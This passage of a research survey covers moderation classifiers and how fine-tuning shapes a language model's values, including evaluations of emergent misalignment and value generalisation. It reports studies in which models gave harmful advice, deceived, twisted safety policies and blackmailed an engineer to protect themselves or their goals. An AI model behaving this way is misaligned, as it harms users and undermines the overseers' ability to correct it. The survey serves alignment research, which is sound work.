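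The model was itself fine-tuned, using an approach that OpenAI developed for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. The approach rewards a model for matching the judgements of human experts when it applies written policies. This teaches the model to apply policies in general instead of fixing one policy in its weights.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) allows a before-and-after comparison with the gpt-oss models from which they came. In the internal test, the prompt contained several policies at once, and an answer counted only if it was right under all of them. The other two columns give F1 on older collections of user messages. All figures are in per cent:

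| Model | All policies correct | OpenAI moderation set (2022) | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5 (with reasoning) | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |

The figures in the first column look low because the model has to be right under every policy at once. With five policies and independent errors, a model that is right 86% of the time under each would get all five right only 47% of the time. Training improved both gpt-oss models on all three tests, with the largest gains where the model had to handle several policies. The policies in that test were OpenAI's own and may have resembled those used in training. An outside developer would probably see gains closer to the smaller ones on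 ToxicChat, a public dataset for which OpenAI used a short prompt written by hand.

OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and that a dedicated classifier may be worth the effort for more complex risks. It gives no figures for this comparison. Reasoning about every message also takes a lot of computing power. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of the total.

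### Choosing a design

No study has compared all three designs using the same starting model, policies and traffic, so any recommendation has to draw on separate experiments.

For a new or frequently revised policy, the evidence favours a model that reads the policy at run time. The gpt-oss results favour a version trained on many policies over the general model it was built from, and the hate-speech results point the same way. That advantage depends on varied training, because a model trained on only one question may ignore a new one, even after 42,000 examples. A much stronger general model may match the trained one, as GPT-5 nearly did, but it costs more per message.

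A single-task classifier is the better choice when the policy is stable, traffic is heavy and false alarms must be very rare. Its training data should cover the whole policy, including harmless content that resembles each harm, and developers should use it only for the task it was trained on. To detect a different harm, such as chemical harm, they should go back to the starting model or train again. If the labels are few and all come from one source, a prompted model is safer than either kind of trained classifier.

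Large systems often combine designs. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out messages about subjects such as biology and self-harm, then has Safety Reasoner examine them. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' systems, a small classifier screened all traffic and passed about 10% to one that needed three times as much compute. Together they used about 43% (1/3 + 0.1) of the compute that the larger classifier would have needed to screen everything. Their final system screens traffic with a linear probe on the features of the model it protects, which adds almost no compute.

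A two-stage system can't recover harmful messages that its first stage misses. If the first stage catches 80% of a new kind of harm and the second catches 95% of what it receives, the system catches 76%. The second stage can read a policy at run time, but that doesn't help with messages it never receives, so the first stage needs its own out-of-distribution tests. Random samples of unflagged traffic work poorly for these tests because misses are rare. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 10,000 would contain at most one miss on average. Generated examples of the new harm, in several formats and languages, give a usable estimate of recall much sooner.

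## Fine-tuning meant to change a model's values

A safety classifier only has to recognise harm, but developers also fine-tune general models to behave well, often on examples of approved answers. This training might narrow a model's values much as it can narrow a classifier's categories. The question of whether it does involves three different abilities. Suppose a restaurant manager gives all the best shifts to his friends.

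- Recognising a value: the model answers yes when asked whether the story involves fairness.
- Judging by it: the model concludes that the manager acted wrongly, or prefers a more even rota to his.
- Acting on it: the model, working as the agent that writes the rota, shares out the good shifts even when the manager hints that he would like something else.

The moral-classification experiment, in which performance fell on loyalty and sanctity, is direct evidence only about how well a model recognises values. Its labels don't distinguish upholding a value from violating it, so a model could learn them perfectly without preferring fairness to cheating.

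Models that endorse a value don't reliably act on it either. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compares the values models endorse with their later responses. GPT-4o's responses matched its stated values at a rate of 0.45 when it answered immediately and 0.42 when it reasoned step by step first. Benevolence was among the values the models endorsed most, but their responses reflected it little better than chance.

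### From approved answers to a narrow rule

The argument that value training narrows values has four steps:

1. The starting model has a broad concept of fairness.
2. A small set of approved answers about fairness also fits many narrower rules.
3. Fine-tuning on those answers leads the model to act on one of the narrower rules.
4. The model then acts fairly in situations like the examples, and less fairly than before in others.

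If thirty approved answers all recommend equal shares of housework, restaurant bills or inheritances, they fit both the concept of fairness and the rule "always divide equally". Under that rule, two students would get equal credit for a report that one of them wrote alone.

Prompted models recognise fairness well enough to support the starting premise, and thirty answers necessarily fit many rules. The claim that training makes the model act on a narrower rule still needs evidence. Even if it does, the model gets worse only if it acted on the broader concept before. If it could recognise fairness but did not act on it, even a crude rule about equal shares would be an improvement.

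Models fine-tuned on the same approved answers can learn different values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the base model Llama 3.1 8B on different sets of invented documents. Both sets described the same tastes in cheese, but one explained them by a preference for affordable things and the other by an attachment to American culture. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, in which the assistant prefers, for example, cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards, the copy trained on the affordability documents consistently chose cheaper options in art, fashion and transport, while the other took more pro-American positions on politics.

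The conversations were consistent with more than one value, and the earlier training determined which one each copy learned. This supports the premise that examples fit several rules, and it shows that which rule a model learns can affect its behaviour in situations very unlike the examples. But both copies learned something broader than a rule about cheese, even though such a rule would have fitted the conversations just as well.

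### Personas and moral theories

Older experiments on judging also found that training can teach a model something broad that its designers didn't intend. For example, the models that Clymer and colleagues trained in 2023 favored internet-like answers. In such work, a persona is a consistent character or manner that a model has picked up from human text.

Clymer and colleagues compared each fine-tuned model with a policy that picks whichever response is more predictable to the pretrained model. The fine-tuned LLaMA-30B agreed with this policy on 70% of the test examples, but chose the response that followed the instruction on only 66%. But the models don't seem to have learned to prefer predictable responses, because how well the policy did on the training data correlated only weakly (0.2) with how often it and the fine-tuned model made the same mistakes. They suggest instead that fine-tuning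 tends to select features that were common in pretraining, such as a helpful or agreeable persona, though they call their evidence weak. Larger models, up to 30 billion parameters, did no better on the tests designed to expose such mistakes.

*MoralReason* (An and Du, 2026) tested whether a model can learn a whole moral theory from a small number of dilemmas. In one, a soldier must decide whether to kill a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. An and Du used Claude Sonnet 4 to determine which of two actions a utilitarian, a deontologist (who reasons from duties) and a virtue ethicist would choose. They kept 171 dilemmas on which the theories disagreed and used 119 of them to train Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning. The model earned 3 points for choosing the theory's action, lost 1 for choosing the other, and earned up to 2 more for using the theory's vocabulary in its reasoning.

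On 50 unseen dilemmas, the score for utilitarianism rose from 0.207 to 0.964 and the score for deontology from 0.207 to 0.657. Training on virtue ethics never raised its score above the starting value of 0.586. These scores are not shares of correct choices. If $s_f$ is the share of dilemmas on which the model agrees with theory $f$, then

$$\text{score}_f = \frac{e^{s_f/\tau}}{\sum_g e^{s_g/\tau}}$$

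where the sum covers all three theories and a small $\tau$ exaggerates the differences between them. With $\tau = 0.1$, a model that agrees with utilitarianism on 90% of dilemmas and with each of the others on 50% scores 0.965. The three theories don't compete on equal terms either. Each dilemma has only two options, so two theories always agree against the third, and a theory that often agrees with another can't score as high as one that usually stands alone.

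The results suggest that a model can learn more from 119 dilemmas than how to answer those particular dilemmas. But the test dilemmas came from the same collection as the training ones, and An and Du report the best score reached at any point in training, which for deontology came halfway through. They also didn't train a model without the reasoning, so the experiment can't show that the reasoning is why the training carried over to new dilemmas.

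### Losing the ability to take the other side

Value training can also affect how well a model represents views it was not trained to favour. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, one for each side of a cultural difference such as individualism and collectivism. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side, with a separate run for each side of six such differences, and repeatedly tested three things:

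- which side the model chose when the prompt mentioned neither
- whether it chose each side when told to
- whether it could tell which answer expressed each side

Supervised fine-tuning soon led the models to choose the trained side on nearly all new questions. They also favoured that side on questions about work and family, which the training data left out, and when they answered in their own words. The training therefore gave the models a general preference that extended beyond the examples.

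The models became worse at following instructions to take the other side, and worse at recognising that side's answers at about the same rate. Both scores were near zero in the final Llama models. A question counted as recognised only if the model identified the answers for both sides, so random guessing would succeed about a quarter of the time and always picking the trained side would never succeed. The models had therefore probably learned to give the trained answer whatever the question was, much as Martin and Roger's cyber-harm classifier kept applying its old rule after the question changed.

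If so, the concept was harder to reach rather than lost, and two other results fit this. Some models that no longer chose the untrained side's answer from a list could still argue for that side in their own words, although further training weakened this ability too. When Dierking and colleagues briefly trained the final Llama models to identify both sides' answers, recognition and steerability (the ability to take a side on request) rose above 90% on new questions, while the models mostly kept their trained preference. The prompts for the two tests were similar, so some of the gain in steerability may come from practice with the wording.

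Reinforcement learning had the same effect, and more so when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weaker. The mathematics shows why even a slight preference in the training signal can become overwhelming. If one answer earns $\Delta$ more reward than another, and $1/\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best policy satisfies

$$\text{odds}_{\text{after}} = \text{odds}_{\text{before}} \times e^{\beta\Delta}$$

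If the starting model is evenly divided and the reward gap is 0.1, the odds become 2.7 to 1 with $\beta = 10$ and 148 to 1 with $\beta = 50$.

Dierking and colleagues propose adding a second penalty that keeps the mix of views close to a target chosen by the developer. For two views, the resulting odds are a weighted geometric average of the odds from ordinary training and the target odds. If ordinary training gives odds of 99 to 1, the target is even and the weights are equal, the result is about 10 to 1. They have tried the method in only two small settings, where it moved the mix closer to the target. The method changes how often each view appears by default, but they have not tested whether it also protects steerability.

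### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a coding request with insecure code and doesn't warn the user. When they asked the model eight selected questions about other subjects, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave almost none. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the model told users to electrocute themselves and argued for wiping out humanity. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. It did not appear when the code in the training examples was secure, or when the user in them asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

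This is close to the opposite of narrowing, in which a model ends up applying only part of a concept. The examples fit a narrow rule, to write insecure code, but the model learned something more like a general tendency to do harm. Pretraining had already taught it what harm is, and fine-tuning on the narrow data seems to have brought that broad concept into use.

Later work casts doubt on how general the tendency is. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, fine-tuned models from several families on insecure code or on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, then asked them 822 questions from real users. They also measured how far each model's features for a question were, before fine-tuning, from its average features for the training prompts. The closer a question was to the training prompts, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to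 be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. That figure is somewhat inflated because it uses the layer that worked best for each model, but many other layers gave similar results.

The form of the examples mattered as well as their content. When Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, the rate of misaligned answers fell by about half on average. They also checked earlier reports that a single direction in a model's features corresponds to misalignment. In the Olmo model, the directions for medical and financial advice were similar (a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical), but those for medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated (−0.04).

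They conclude that the model doesn't simply switch to an evil persona, partly because prompting for such a persona affects near and distant questions alike. This evidence counts against a complete switch, but fine-tuning could still strengthen a persona more for some inputs than for others.

The usual way of measuring the effect is also crude. Most studies report the share of misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions. Domingues and colleagues instead measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, in eight open models after fine-tuning on each of 13 datasets, and excluded test questions on the training subject. They expressed each change as a share of the room for deterioration:

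$$\text{shift} = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

where $r$ is the rate of the behaviour. A rise from 10% to 55% is a shift of 0.5. The table averages the shifts over the 13 datasets and adds the change in the share of coherent answers:

| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −0.230 |
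| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −0.111 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | −0.265 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | −0.142 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −0.167 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | −0.129 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | −0.009 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | −0.001 |

Larger models weren't consistently more or less susceptible, and the two newest models were the least affected. The result for Qwen3.8-27B may reflect the method more than the model's values, because LoRA left much of the model's unusual architecture unchanged. The deception figures look dramatic partly because the models were already deceptive in 46% to 70% of these tests, which left little room for deception to increase.

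The eight standard questions tracked the average shift well (a correlation of 0.84) but often did not show which behaviours had changed. Averaged over the models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to those questions, yet discrimination rose by 0.18. A developer who used only the standard questions would have concluded that this training was harmless.

### What decides between a narrow rule and a broad trait

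Fine-tuning on one subject may make a model misaligned on others because, as Anna Soligo and colleagues found, a generally misaligned solution is easier to learn and more stable than one confined to the training subject. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites this finding and reports tests of several learning-rate schedules on risky financial advice. None fitted the advice equally well while leaving the model noticeably better behaved outside finance. In most runs, the better a model fitted its narrow data, the more misaligned it became on other subjects.

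Another possibility is that any further training weakens a model's earlier safety training. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this when they trained models on answers from a chemistry forum. Even the most popular answers caused some misalignment, though the least popular ones caused more. But when Domingues and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts with good answers instead of bad ones, the models hardly changed, which suggests that this weakening is a minor cause.

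The experiments fit a simple explanation, although none of them tests it directly. Training makes whichever change most easily brings the model's answers closer to the examples. A well-behaved model rarely gives users insecure code without warning them, so a greater willingness to do harm makes all 6,000 examples more likely at once. If the user needs the same code for a security class, providing it involves no ill will, and that change no longer helps. When a model that already recognises loyalty is trained on labelled tweets, its answers differ from the labels mostly because of annotators' habits, so a rule about patriotic vocabulary may be enough to match them. Approved answers that the model would have given anyway leave almost nothing to change, so training on them should neither broaden nor narrow its values.

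Good behaviour can spread in the same way as bad. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, mixed a small share of conversations that reward traits such as honesty and openness to correction into OpenAI's usual reinforcement learning. On 44 of 53 tests, covering behaviour such as deception, harmful advice and cheating on tasks, the model did better than one trained with the same amount of computing power. When the added conversations were all about health, the model still improved on tests unrelated to health. It also became harder to steer towards harmful answers, but stayed just as responsive to prompts asking for more helpful ones.

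This result is evidence against the idea that examples from one domain usually teach a model a rule only for that domain. It also differs from the loss of steerability that Dierking and colleagues found, perhaps because Jagadeesh and colleagues mixed their examples into much broader training and none of the traits they studied required the model to favour one side of a reasonable disagreement.

Training a model on one value can also change how well it follows others, and it is hard to guess which from their names. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained four base models on one value at a time, using 49 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, and measured how far each model then followed 66 values. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted whether training on one would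 promote the other (a correlation of 0.05). Similarity between the model's internal features when it applied the two values predicted this much better (0.45, out of a possible 0.89 or so). A team that trains a model to be fair therefore can't assume that the values nearest to fairness in its own list will benefit most.

### Mixing value data with general data

A cautious way to teach a model values is to make value data a small part of a larger training set. Zeng and Mai (2026), in *A Unified Moral-Value Dataset for Instruction Tuning*, combined three collections of moral judgements into 421,662 examples and mixed them with general instructions in different proportions. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on each mixture, then asked it whether it agreed with a value and which of two actions it would take. The F1 score for how well the two answers matched was 0.8485 with no value data, 0.8521 with 10%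 and 0.8378 with 70%.

The best mixture beat training without value data by less than 0.004, in a single training run, and Zeng and Mai call their results inconclusive. The test measures consistency, so a model that rejected fairness and acted unfairly would do well on it. The labels are also uncertain. A classifier filled in the missing ratings for moral foundations, and it chose the exact rating only 54% of the time, though it was nearly always within one step. Scores on general tasks hardly depended on the mixture, but the model trained on value data alone couldn't answer in the required format, which is a good practical reason to include some general instructions.

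### Teaching principles with their reasons

Developers increasingly try to teach a model why an answer is right. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. In October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI reorganised the framework around five values, including honesty and care, arguing that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. OpenAI is also exploring training methods meant to teach models why the principles matter. If training examples alone fit too many rules, teaching the reasons behind them might rule out the narrow ones.

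Anthropic has published the most direct tests of this. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used scenarios in which an AI agent can protect itself or its goals by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer. Claude Sonnet 4 acted unethically in 22% of tests. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%. Training it instead on newly generated responses that were more likely to discuss the ethics of the choice lowered the rate to about 3%. The assistant's actions were acceptable in both sets, so something in the explanations made the difference, although the new responses may also have been better in other ways.

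Training on situations so close to the test lowered the measured rate of misbehaviour but did not improve the model's results on separate, automated audits of its conduct. Of these results, this one comes closest to the narrow rule that the argument predicts, but the training only limited the improvement to a narrow area and did not make the model behave worse elsewhere.

Training on a different dataset generalised better. In this dataset, the assistant gives thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma, so the assistant has nothing to gain. This training matched the best result from the similar scenarios with about 1/28 as much text, and the model also did better on an automated audit. Most of the benefit depended on a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution. Without that step, the model misbehaved 19% of the time.

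Reasons have a smaller advantage over a longer list of rules than over the rules alone. Li, Wichers and colleagues wrote three specifications with the same five rules. One contained only the rules, one added the reasons for them, and one added detailed subrules of the same total length as the reasons. They trained each Qwen model on documents about one specification, then on conversations that followed it. Both additions reduced unethical actions. The clearest difference was in how often a model twisted its safety policy to justify harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, this fell from 20% with the rules alone to 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. In Qwen3-32B, it fell from 6% to 2% and 0%.

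The documents worked much less well on their own. In a separate test, combining documents and conversations cut Qwen2.5-32B's rate of unethical actions from 68% to 5%, and neither part alone came close. This may help explain a negative result in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026). The researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about fictional AIs that behave well, including why each AI rejected the alternative. They then gave the model ordinary reasoning training with no examples of good conduct. The documents improved its answers to questions that closely resembled the stories. In conversations, the model did at least as well on every test as one trained without the documents, but so did a model trained on stories about badly behaved AIs. The two sets of stories gave different results on only two of these tests. Stories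 about well-behaved AIs did more to prevent blackmail, while stories about badly behaved AIs did more to increase concern for human well-being. In agent tasks, all three models had about the same average scores.

The tests comparing training on reasons with training on examples mostly concern one kind of misconduct, in which an agent does harm to protect itself or its goals. They don't show whether training on reasons would keep a model from reducing fairness to equal shares. To find out, researchers could train one model on the thirty approved answers alone and another on the same answers with reasons, then test both models and the starting model on the case of the two students. They would ask each model whether the case involves fairness, have it judge a proposed split of the credit, and have it divide the credit itself while working as a teacher's assistant. If a model still identifies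 the unfairness but awards equal credit, the training has changed how it acts without damaging its concept of fairness.
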